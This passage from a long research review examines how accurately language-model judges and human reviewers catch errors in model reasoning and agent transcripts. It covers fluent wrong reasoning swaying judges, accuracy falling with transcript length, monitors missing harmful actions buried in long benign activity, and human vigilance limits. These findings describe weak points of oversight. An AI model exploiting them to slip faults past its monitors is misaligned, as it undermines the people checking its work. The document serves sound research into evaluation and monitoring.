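| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 71% → 92% | 9% → 44% | 0.62 → 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% → 76.2% | 55% → 77% | 9% → 25% | 0.46 → 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% → 74.0% | 70% → 71% | 11% → 17% | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 50% → 14% | 16% → 4% | 0.35 → 0.10 |

Qwen3-8B would have judged answers far better without the reasoning. In 34% of all cases, it rejected a wrong answer and then accepted it after reading the reasoning. One question was about the identity of the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video. The reasoning first placed the song on the wrong album, then moved smoothly to a wrong name. Tu and colleagues suspect that weak judges accept such reasoning because it is coherent, even when it builds on an early mistake.

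All seven judges classed as weak were less accurate on these answers when they saw the reasoning. One of them, GLM4-Z1-32B, scored 79.4% without the reasoning, higher than any of the three strong judges, but 52.8% with it, so judging well from answers alone did not prevent the drop.

On GSM8K, the same weakness looked like an improvement. Qwen3-8B's agreement rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it was given the reasoning, but 94% of the answers were right and it passed 99% of all answers. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 60% to 13%.

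Qwen3-8B accepted its own answers at nearly the same rate whether it gave a verdict immediately after answering (61.4%) or acted as a separate judge shown the same reasoning (61.7%). Without the reasoning, the separate judge accepted 53.7%.

### Do strong judges use reasoning as evidence?

A defender of full reading can reply that the problem is weak judges and that better ones would fix it. The Natural Questions results partly support this. Claude switched from accepting a wrong answer to rejecting it in 16.6% of all cases and made the opposite change in only 0.6%. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved on both agreement and informedness.

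But Claude's gain depended on most of the answers being wrong. The reasoning made it stricter, raising the share of right answers it rejected from 9% to 44%. If half the answers had been right and its catch and false-alarm rates had stayed the same, the reasoning would have lowered its agreement with the truth from 81% to 74%. The extra rejections were not random, because Claude caught 92% of wrong answers, and random rejections would have brought that to only 82% at the same false-alarm rate. It may have found real errors in the reasoning, or it may only have raised its standard for "certain", and we can't tell which from binary verdicts. A judge that rejected every answer unread would have agreed with the truth 76.8% of the time, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3.1 did with the reasoning.

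The gains also mostly disappeared when a better model wrote the answers. The table shows the strong judges' agreement on Natural Questions, again first without the reasoning and then with it.

| Who answered | Right answers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.2% | 75.8% → 84.0% | 63.4% → 76.2% | 74.0% → 74.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.2% | 77.2% → 77.2% | 62.8% → 61.8% | 73.6% → 70.2% |
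| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 73.0% → 70.4% | 64.0% → 67.4% | 74.6% → 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.4% | 90.0% → 55.8% | 80.4% → 49.0% | 88.0% → 51.6% |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the reply. GPT-4o caught 83% of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers when it saw only the answers, but 13% when it also saw the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well organized even when it is wrong. Whether a judge is strong enough may therefore depend on the model it is judging, which is a problem for anyone evaluating the best models available.

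Results on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, didn't support reading the whole trace either. On Qwen3-8B's answers, Claude's agreement fell from 84.6% to 78.4%, DeepSeek-V3.1's from 78.6% to 76.8%, and GPT-4o's from 78.8% to 78.4%. DeepSeek-V3.1's rejection rate for right answers rose from 38% to 68%.

For MATH500, Tu and colleagues also built a set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers, so that a judge could not score better just by becoming stricter or more lenient. GPT-4o's agreement fell from 95.7% to 90.0%, which amounts to eight more mistakes. Claude made two more mistakes and DeepSeek-V3.1 made three more, which could easily be chance. Llama3-8B, a weak judge, was the only one of the six tested to improve, from 52.9% to 63.6%.

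### What judges react to

To find out what in the reasoning influenced the judges, Tu and colleagues inserted four sentences of general knowledge into Qwen3-8B's reasoning on Natural Questions. In one version, the sentences were all true but irrelevant, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days, so they broke the flow without adding an error. In other versions, some or all of the sentences were false, such as that the orbit takes 100 days. The table shows the share of answers that each judge accepted. In this sample, 44.8% of the answers were correct.

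| Judge | Unaltered reasoning | True sentences at the start | True sentences at the end | False sentences at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 47.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

Breaking the flow made nearly all the judges accept fewer answers, and a break at the start had a larger effect than one at the end. False sentences usually lowered acceptance further, but adding more of them didn't always lower it more. GPT-4o accepted 7.8% of answers with three false sentences and 23.4% with four.

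None of the insertions changed an answer, so an evaluator who could ignore irrelevant text would have given the same verdicts. With the true sentences at the start, GPT-4o must have rejected at least 59% of the correct answers, and DeepSeek-V3.1 nearly 98%. The premise of Blackwell's theorem fails for these judges after a few dozen extra words. Part of the reaction may be reasonable, since a model that breaks off to discuss the Earth's orbit is arguably less trustworthy, but that hardly justifies rejecting almost everything.

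The judges in these experiments also had to answer in one word, without reasoning first. OpenAI found that judges improve when they reason for longer, and improve faster when they can see the judged model's reasoning than when they see only its actions. Judges that can reason might therefore resist fluent mistakes better than these did. However, *Reasoning Jury* (2026) found that single judges, even frontier models, do poorly at identifying defects in long reasoning traces.

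The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of verdict. OpenAI's judges had to work out what a model had done or what had influenced it, and the trace is often the best record of that. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the judges had to decide whether an answer was true. If a model misremembers a date, its reasoning may repeat the wrong date several times without containing any evidence of the right one. Such reasoning would help an ideal judge little and do it no harm, but it can make a real judge much less accurate. The case for sending the full trace is therefore much stronger for questions about conduct than for questions of fact. For a question of fact, the operator could have the judge assess the answer alone, then assess it again with the reasoning, and look into any case where the two verdicts differ.

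## The case that length makes model judges worse

A judge reading an agent's transcript often has to say where the agent went wrong as well as whether it did. Several studies have tested judges against errors that people had marked in transcripts. Judges do badly on long transcripts, but the scores mix several kinds of mistake, and part of the decline with length may come from how researchers measure it.

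### Listing the errors in a whole trace

The *TRAIL* benchmark, which Deshpande and colleagues published in May 2025, contains 148 traces with 841 marked errors, an average of 5.7 per trace. About four fifths of the traces come from agents answering research questions and the rest from coding agents. The judge receives a whole trace in one request and must list every error with its type and the step where it occurred. The types range from badly formatted tool calls to invented results.

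The best of the eight models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the type and the step right 18% of the time on research traces and 5% on coding traces, which are more than twice as long on average. Three of the eight, including OpenAI's o3, could not process the coding traces because they exceeded the models' input limits.

Scores also fell with length across individual inputs. The correlation with length was −0.38 for finding the right step, −0.30 for naming the right types of error and −0.29 for getting both right. These correlations are moderate, with length statistically accounting for about a seventh of the variation in finding the right step. Reasoning effort also mattered. On research traces, o3 found the right step 33% of the time at low effort and 54% at high effort.

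Newer models have not done clearly better. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) ran three of them on the same benchmark in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*. The table lists their results under those of two of the original models, first for research traces and then for coding traces. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a judge finds more of the real errors and reports fewer false ones.

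| Judge | Types of error (F1) | Right step | Right step and type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.39 → 0.15 | 55% → 24% | 18% → 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.22 → 0.17 | 11% → 0% | 3% → 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 → 0.50 | 29% → 7% | 15% → 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.35 → 0.41 | 34% → 0% | 11% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.24 → 0.33 | 26% → 7% | 9% → 0.3% |

The three newer models were slightly better at naming the types of error in coding traces than in research traces, but they could hardly ever locate the errors. Even these scores are too high, because they exclude the 6% to 9% of research traces and 23% to 29% of coding traces that were too long to process. *AgentCompass* (2025), a commercial system that analyzes a trace in several stages, also did worse on *TRAIL*'s coding traces, where it found the right step 25% of the time, compared with 66% on research traces.

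The newer results warrant caution. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which sells an evaluation product, and they present whole-trace judging as the baseline that their own system beats. Oddly, Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse than its predecessor at finding the right step, perhaps because the two teams prompted the models differently.

The scores for the right step are also lower than poor reading would explain. Madvil and colleagues define this measure as the share of the judge's reported steps that annotators had also marked. Annotators marked 39% of the steps in research traces and 19% of those in coding traces, so a judge that reported steps at random would have beaten all three newer models on both sets. Judges have to identify each step by a 16-character code, and they may sometimes have copied the wrong one. The labels are also inconsistent. In one trace, an agent repeatedly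 called a page-scrolling tool with invalid arguments, and the annotators sometimes marked the model's call as the error and sometimes the tool's response, so a judge that noticed the mistake every time could still have lost points.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Qi and colleagues gave judges a narrower task. Each judge received a failed run and had to identify the step with the one critical error, and its answer counted only if it exactly matched the annotators' step. They built TrajErrBench, a set of 486 runs from customer-service and coding tasks, and added runs from two earlier benchmarks. A judge picking a step at random from a 29-step run has a 1 in 29 chance of being right, or 3.4%. The table gives this approximate chance level for each kind of run, along with the range of scores for seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

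| Kind of run | Average steps | Chance level | Exact-step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams of agents, generated automatically | 9 | 11% | 29–47% |
| Research questions | 29 | 3.5% | 20–35% |
| Customer service (TrajErrBench) | 29 | 3.4% | 42–53% |
| Teams of agents, built by hand | 52 | 1.9% | 12–28% |
| Online shopping | 52 | 1.9% | 14–32% |
| Simulated household tasks | 60 | 1.7% | 9–19% |
| Coding (TrajErrBench) | 120 | 0.8% | 7–17% |

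All seven models did much worse on the coding runs than on the customer-service runs. The smallest drop was from 43% to 17%, and the largest was from 47% to 7%.

The two sets also involve different tasks. In one, an agent talks to a customer about a flight or a purchase. In the other, it explores and edits a large body of code, and even the annotators agreed less often on these runs. The type of task can affect scores even when length is similar. The runs on research questions are as long as the customer-service ones, but every model scored at least 9 percentage points lower on them. Most models also did better on the customer-service runs than on the automatically generated ones, which are less than a third as long.

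Qi and colleagues also grouped runs by length. The models and the existing diagnostic systems scored between 35% and 50% on short runs and below 15% on the longest. Their own system, which compresses distant parts of a run, stayed above 20%. The longest group presumably contains mostly coding runs, so this comparison doesn't fully separate length from the kind of task either.

Exact-step accuracy would fall with length even if judges read long runs as well as short ones. In an example with invented numbers, a judge always recognizes the critical step, but also has a 5% chance of suspecting each of the other steps, and picks at random among its suspects. In a run of 29 steps, it wrongly suspects an average of 1.4 steps and names the right one 53% of the time. In a run of 120 steps, it wrongly suspects an average of six and is right 17% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's actual scores on the two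 sets were 52.5% and 17.4%. Gemini probably doesn't work like this, but the example shows that accuracy can drop this much without the judge becoming any worse at assessing a single step.

When Qi and colleagues also accepted any of the three steps before the critical one, the judges scored between 51% and 66% on customer service and between 13% and 26% on coding, so being a step or two early did not explain most of their errors.

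The judges also did not see the long runs in full. Qi and colleagues cut each step to 2,048 characters and capped each run at 16,384 tokens, which leaves an average of less than 140 tokens per step in a 120-step run. These limits may have removed some of the evidence. However, raising the limit to 8,192 characters per step reduced the share of shortened steps from 27% to 3.5% without improving accuracy, which was 26.0% at 2,048 characters, 20.0% at 4,096 and 24.7% at 8,192. The study is therefore good evidence that judges struggle with runs that have many steps, but it provides little evidence about inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

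### Where the decline begins

Studies disagree about how long a text has to be before judges become less accurate. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (February 2025) asked models, including GPT-4o and others of its generation, to find all the faulty sections in reasoning traces from models such as DeepSeek-R1. The judges' F1 was already markedly lower at 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than at 1,000 to 3,000. Length had less effect on models trained to score one section at a time, though they were less accurate overall.

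*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), however, found that length made little difference when models checked proofs in a simple formal language. The proofs had up to a few hundred steps and were well under 10,000 tokens long. A checker of such proofs knows exactly what makes a step valid, which is seldom true of someone judging an agent's decisions.

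Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, asked judges to choose the better of two agent runs. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Reward models, which scored each run separately and so had half as much to read at a time, lost accuracy more gradually. But no run in the set is longer than 30,000 tokens, and the average run in every category is below 7,000. Only the longest pairs can have passed 32,000 tokens, so the results for that group may depend on a handful of cases. When a user changed the request partway through a run, weak judges often rewarded the agent for carrying out the original request, which fits the idea that judges lose track of long runs.

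More recent models do better at these lengths. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on pairs of responses to inputs of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 chose the better response about 81% of the time without reasoning and 83% with it. The best of the "decision models", which are built to give quick verdicts, reached 71%. The stronger decision models lost less accuracy as inputs grew. Only 17 of the 243 pairs were in the 64,000-token group, so the test gives little information about traces above 50,000 tokens.

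In much longer transcripts, frontier models from early 2026 missed harmful actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. This result is more direct evidence about the catch rate than *TRAIL* is, because a judge could succeed without naming the type of error or copying out a code.

Long proofs also test whether length makes judges worse. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found that frontier models missed critical errors when checking advanced proofs, and that the models best at writing proofs were not always the best at checking them. The mathematics was hard enough to cause such misses at any length, so these findings only weakly support the case against long inputs.

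### How a verdict can fail

These studies count different things as failures. A judge can miss a fault, raise a false alarm, blame the wrong step, give a different verdict when rerun, or return no verdict. According to *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), a judge that misclassifies only 10% to 15% of runs can substantially change the ranking of the agents.

Misses and false alarms often occur together. In the February 2025 study of reasoning traces, the best judge, GPT-4 Turbo, missed 43% of the faulty sections, and 63% of the sections it flagged were false alarms. An evaluator could not tell from its F1 score of 0.41 alone which problem was worse.

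In the proof-checking study, false alarms were the most common mistake for every model. The study included nearly five times as many sound proofs as faulty ones, so the models had more opportunities for false alarms than for misses. DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 sound proofs, so its informedness was zero at best. DeepSeek-Reasoner had the highest rate of missed faults, passing 28 of the 53 faulty proofs.

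Longer runs also create more opportunities for false alarms. If the judge in the earlier illustration had to decide whether a run contained any error, it would suspect at least one step in 77% of error-free runs with 29 steps and in 99.8% of those with 120. To keep its false-alarm rate down on long runs, it would have to require stronger evidence before flagging a step, and so would miss more real errors. A lower catch rate could therefore mean that the judge had become more cautious about flagging errors rather than that it had failed to notice them. Distinguishing the two would require measuring both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate at several lengths.

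Blaming the wrong step is a separate problem from missing a failure or inventing one. Qi and colleagues told their judges that every run had failed, so the judges could only be wrong about where the failure began. Someone who needs only a pass or a fail can tolerate such mistakes, but they are more serious for a developer who wants to repair the agent. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* also separately counts cases where the model rightly rejects a proof but cannot find the error.

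An unstable verdict is harder to notice, because a single verdict looks the same whether or not a second would agree with it. Qi and colleagues had one model judge each run 40 times, with some randomness in its answers, and took the most common answer. Its accuracy was 29.6%, compared with 25.7% for a single answer without the randomness. Voting could make a difference only if the 40 answers sometimes disagreed, so at least some of the verdicts must have varied. To find out whether length makes verdicts less stable, one would have to judge short and long runs repeatedly and compare how often the verdicts changed.

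Model judges comparing two runs can also show "trajectory-length bias", which *BabelJudge* (2026) defines as a preference for the longer run whether or not its extra steps add anything.

Some long inputs produce no verdict. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), judges had to assess every step of an agent's work on a computer, often hundreds of them, in a single request. Several models returned errors because the request was too large, contained too many images or exceeded the input limit. How a study counts such cases can change its conclusion. Two decision models in *To Jev or Not to Jev* could read only 32,000 tokens at a time and scored about 46% when unread items counted as wrong. On the items they answered, they scored 74% and 70%, about as well as the best decision models in the test.

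## How human reviewers fare with long material

Researchers score model judges against labels from people, and people also make mistakes with long material. Psychologists have studied such mistakes since the 1940s, but mostly in people watching clocks or searching X-rays and cluttered pictures. There is less evidence about people checking long texts, and very little about people reading agents' transcripts.

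### Watching for a long time

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth described experiments in which people watched a clock-like dial and reported the rare moments when its hand moved two steps instead of one. They caught fewer double steps as the session went on, a decline now called the vigilance decrement. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically comes within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, and half of it in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

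Psychologists disagree about why the catch rate falls. People may lose sensitivity, meaning they become worse at telling a signal from a non-signal, or they may adopt a stricter criterion, meaning they want stronger evidence before they report anything. A stricter criterion also lowers the false-alarm rate. Reviews in the 1970s mostly attributed the decline to the criterion, but a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 conditions from 42 studies found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority of them, with an average effect size of 0.71.

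Later critics argued that this loss of sensitivity could be an artifact. Most vigilance tasks produce hardly any false alarms, so when people become stricter, the false-alarm rate can barely fall and only the catch rate visibly drops. In one experiment, people had to spot the names of four-legged animals, and some of them also saw lures, the names of animals without four legs. When the researchers compared responses to only the targets and the lures, the loss of sensitivity disappeared but the stricter criterion remained. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artifacts occur but don't think they justify concluding that sensitivity never falls. They also describe evidence for a third cause, lapses, in which people stop paying attention for a while and miss whatever happens.

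Informedness has the same weakness. In an invented example, a reader who catches 80% of faults with a false-alarm rate of 1% has an informedness of 0.79. If the reader starts to require stronger evidence before flagging a fault, but is still just as able to recognize faults, then under the standard bell-curve model the catch rate could fall to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 0.2%, which would lower informedness to 0.60. A lower score late in a long session would therefore not prove that the reader had become worse at recognizing faults.

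Reading a long trace takes hours, long enough for a vigilance decrement to develop. But the signals in most vigilance experiments vanish within moments, whereas a transcript stays on the screen and its reader can slow down or go back. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that catch rates do not decline when the signals stay visible. The laboratory results therefore probably overstate how much time alone impairs someone reading at their own pace. Lapses of attention seem a more likely problem, since anyone can read several pages without taking them in.

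### When faults are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and were much quicker to decide that a picture contained no tool.

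*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches where targets appeared 40% to 60% of the time with searches where they appeared at most 30% of the time, usually 2% to 5%. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

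The model of costly attention similarly predicts that an evaluator catches a smaller share of faults when faults are rarer. As long as the evaluator reads at all, the odds of flagging a faulty trace divided by the odds of flagging a sound one stay the same however rare faults are. Measured by this ratio, sensitivity is constant and only the criterion shifts. The match is rough because psychologists usually measure sensitivity by d′, which would fall somewhat for the model's evaluator as faults became rarer.

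Expertise did not reliably change the effect in the meta-analysis, so professional evaluators may be as prone to it as novices. The shift was larger, however, when people learned after every picture whether they had been right, presumably because they kept being told that there had been nothing to find. People who read transcripts seldom get such feedback, so many of the laboratory figures may exaggerate the problem for them.

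Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, gave participants no feedback. Each of the 60 participants searched 1,420 displays for a T among L shapes, with a T in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. This doesn't necessarily contradict the meta-analysis, because the criterion may shift less without feedback, leaving mind wandering to explain more of the effect. The displays were also nearly identical, which made the task unusually boring.

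Some misses in searches for rare targets are hasty responses that people can correct. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people missed fewer of these targets when they could change their last response. This may work more often in some tasks than in others, but letting an evaluator revise a verdict takes very little effort.

Reviewers can miss a rare kind of fault even when faults in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An evaluator with a long list of possible faults could likewise get good at finding the usual ones and stop looking for the rest.

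These results apply best to an evaluator checking for bad conduct in transcripts that are nearly all sound. Someone diagnosing failed runs knows that each contains a critical error, even if it occupies only one step in 120, so they have less reason to give up early. The comparison is also limited because judging a search display takes seconds, while a verdict on a transcript may require hours of reading and depend on how several distant passages fit together.

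People also shift their criterion when the consequences of a mistake change. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, studied tennis umpires before and after top tournaments introduced Hawk-Eye, a ball-tracking system that can overrule a call. Umpires made fewer mistakes overall after Hawk-Eye arrived. They also called more balls in, so they made fewer wrong "out" calls and more wrong "in" calls. Almog and colleagues explain the change with a model of limited attention in which umpires dislike being overruled, especially for calling a good ball out. The study suggests that an audited evaluator may pay more attention but also favor whichever mistake is less embarrassing. It has no bearing on stamina, because line calls take a fraction of a second.

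### Missing the second fault

Radiologists have long known that finding one abnormality in an image makes them more likely to miss another. They called this "satisfaction of search" because they thought the first finding satisfied the reader, who then stopped looking. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reports that such misses can account for up to a third of certain kinds of radiological reading error.

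Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested the theory in *Satisfaction of search* with faint faces hidden in pictures of forests. Each picture contained zero, one or two faces, and participants had to mark every face they found. Some participants were given a picture with only a hard-to-see face, and others were given the same picture with an easy-to-see face added.

| Participants | Hard face found when alone | Hard face found beside an easy one |
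|---|---|---|
| 60 members of the public | 58% | 48% |
| 18 radiologists | 69% | 50% |

Members of the public tended to stop searching early once they had found one face. They gave up after an average of 16.5 seconds when they missed the only face in a picture, but after 12.8 seconds when they found the easy face and missed the hard one. People who habitually searched longer after finding a first face also found more of the second faces.

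Early stopping isn't the whole explanation, because in other experiments radiologists spent as long on images with two abnormalities as on images with one and still missed more. A first find may prepare people to see only similar targets, or it may use up some of their working memory. Adamo and colleagues also warn that common ways of measuring the effect have exaggerated it. When researchers reanalyzed one set of data with a less biased method, the effect size fell from 1.63 to 0.95.

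Failed agent runs often contain more than one error. The 50 that Qi and colleagues examined had an average of 7.6. Stopping at the first serious error does little harm if the evaluator only has to pass or fail the run, but it could do a lot if they have to list every error or decide which one caused the failure. The comparison with radiology has limits, though, because errors in a transcript often lead to one another. A wrong assumption at step 10 may help the reader notice the bad edit at step 40, whereas finding one hidden face doesn't help the reader find the next.

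In laboratory experiments, people found more second targets when the experimenters removed the first from the display once they had found it. It might similarly help an evaluator to record an error, hide or correct that passage, and then continue as though the transcript had been sound up to that point. Nobody seems to have tested this on transcripts.

### Judging text in small units

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), an early study of how people check long generated texts, surveyed 162 papers on long-form summarization and found that 73% did not have people evaluate long summaries. Of the 44 that did, 37 asked them to judge a whole summary at once.

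Krishna and colleagues compared two methods: rating how faithful a whole summary is to its source, and judging the summary piece by piece. They used 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles, with three annotators for each. For the second method, annotators marked each clause or similar unit as faithful or not, and the score was the share of faithful units. The table gives the average spread (standard deviation) between annotators' scores on a 100-point scale.

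| Summaries | Whole summary | Unit by unit |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying allowed | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Some of this improvement comes from averaging many small judgments, since mistakes in opposite directions cancel out and the score varies less than one overall rating would. Closer agreement doesn't guarantee that the annotators are right. But judging by units also records where each error is. The two methods ranked the summarization systems in the same order.

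The study also tested whether annotators could judge only a random half of the units in each summary. The resulting scores had a Kendall's τ of 0.89 with the scores from all the units. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, 0.89 means that about 94% of pairs stayed in the same order. The half-scores reused some judgments from the full scores, so the match looks somewhat better than it would with fresh annotators. Annotators also differed more from one another when each judged fewer units.

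Partial reading is much safer for estimating average quality than for finding a rare fault. If 20% of the clauses in a summary are unfaithful, a reader who checks a random half of them will usually see that the summary is poor. But if a transcript contains one forbidden action, a reader who checks a random half of the steps has a 50% chance of missing it.

The annotators also had to compare each summary with its source, and Krishna and colleagues tried pointing them to the relevant sentences. This helped only when the summary was mostly correct or copied much of the source's wording. A wrong claim often has no matching sentence in the source, so a tool that looks for one may show the reader nothing useful.

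The summaries averaged just over 200 words, and their sources averaged between 3,100 and 5,200 words. A summary and its source together come to perhaps 4,400 to 7,200 tokens, a small fraction of a typical agent run.

### Do annotators agree about agent runs?

TrajErrBench, the collection of failed runs that Qi and colleagues built to test model judges, provides figures on agreement for much longer records. Three people from a pool of 20 trained annotators independently chose the critical error in each run. The measure of agreement is Fleiss' kappa,

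κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the share of pairs of annotators who gave the same label and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Two people picking one step at random from 120 would rarely coincide, so for this task kappa is close to plain pairwise agreement.

| What annotators had to decide | Customer-service runs (29 steps on average) | Coding runs (120 steps on average) |
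|---|---|---|
| Which step was the critical error | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Which phase of the agent's work it belonged to | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| What the error contradicted, such as the instructions or an earlier result | 0.41 | 0.38 |

Annotators agreed less about the longer runs, but those runs also differed in subject matter. A customer-service agent has a written policy and a small set of tools, so an annotator can often point to the rule it broke. In the coding runs, the critical error was most often a poor choice of approach, which is harder to trace to one step. Agreement was also low on the short runs in the last row, so length cannot be the only source of difficulty.

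The coding figure also overstates agreement. Qi and colleagues annotated 110 coding runs, then dropped 24 because no two of the three annotators had chosen the same step. Pairwise agreement on the remaining 86 was 67%, which implies that all three annotators agreed on only about half of them. Counting the dropped runs as complete disagreement lowers pairwise agreement to about 52%.

The annotators also saw details of each failure, such as which tests had failed, and the critical steps that three models had suggested. These suggestions could have drawn them towards the same answer, although no single model consistently determined the final label. The failure details probably helped a great deal too. On the coding runs, GPT-5.4's suggestions matched the final labels 56% of the time, compared with 10% when it judged a shortened run without those details. Some of that gap may reflect annotators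 following the suggestions, but it also fits the idea that evaluators often err because they lack information rather than because they read too little.

In a separate pilot, three computer-science students marked every faulty step in 50 failed runs, not just the critical one. These runs averaged 27 steps, about as many as the customer-service runs, yet kappa was only 0.54. It fell to 0.38 when the students judged whether each non-critical error was later repaired, stayed harmless or affected the outcome. Kappas from different tasks are not strictly comparable, but people evidently find it hard to list all the errors even in fairly short runs.

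Narrow questions can produce much better agreement. In *SecondChance* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors, two of the authors answered six questions about each of ten customer-service conversations. They had the full record and the agent's policy, and could answer "unsure". They agreed with each other and with the AI's labels on all 60 answers. However, ten conversations is a very small sample, and authors who know their own definitions are not typical annotators.

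### People reading agent transcripts

There is little direct evidence about how well people find faults in agent transcripts. The most relevant experiments are three studies, each with 12 participants, in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user and shows a record of its plans, actions and screenshots.

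In the first study, employees of a large technology company supervised three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Among attempts that finished in time and without technical problems, the person and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of the savings from an aquarium pass. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart contained only two. These failure rates depend partly on how often the agent made mistakes and whether the user could fix them, so they don't directly measure how often users missed mistakes.

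Participants complained that the record was long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter presentations. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organized around the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Some model judges similarly accept wrong answers because the reasoning behind them is fluent.

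The third study tested a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than people using the old interface. With 12 participants, a modest gain in accuracy could easily have gone undetected. The higher confidence is still a concern, since a confident evaluator is less likely to recheck the work.

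*Atlas* (2026) reports interviews with 12 researchers and research engineers about their use of coding agents, with runs lasting from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours. The interviews give a sense of the workload but don't measure accuracy. The participants found it hard to tell how the agents' outputs advanced their research goals. Reading more of the transcript may not solve this problem, which is different from spotting a faulty step.

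In their practical guide, Dubois and colleagues consider it impractical to read every transcript in a large dataset. They suggest reading some in full, checking only the start and end of others, and looking at about five turns on either side of a suspicious moment. However, a reviewer who read only the start and end would miss many of the critical errors in TrajErrBench, which often came in the middle or later part of a run.

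None of these studies measured how many of the same faults people caught in transcripts of different lengths. The closest evidence is the drop in agreement from customer-service runs to coding runs, which could come from the subject matter rather than the length. The laboratory research gives good reason to expect human readers to miss rare faults and second faults, but it doesn't show how much worse a person will do with 100,000 tokens than with 10,000.

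## How uneven attention distorts comparisons between outputs

Evaluators often read two outputs and say which is better, a method called pairwise comparison. Developers use these votes to train reward models, whose scores guide a language model's further training, and leaderboard operators use them to rank AI systems. A single vote records only which output won, so producing scores requires combining many votes.

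The usual way to do this is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output i a score rᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))).

The log odds of a win, ln(P / (1 − P)), then equal the difference between the two scores. An output with a lead of 2 wins 88% of votes, one with a lead of 1 wins 73%, and outputs with equal scores each win 50%. Researchers choose the scores that make the observed votes most likely, so two outputs that split the votes evenly get nearly the same score.

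Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, argues that this can be a mistake when evaluators have limited attention. In Xing's version, the log odds are

ℓᵢⱼ = ηᵢⱼ + βᵢⱼ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ),

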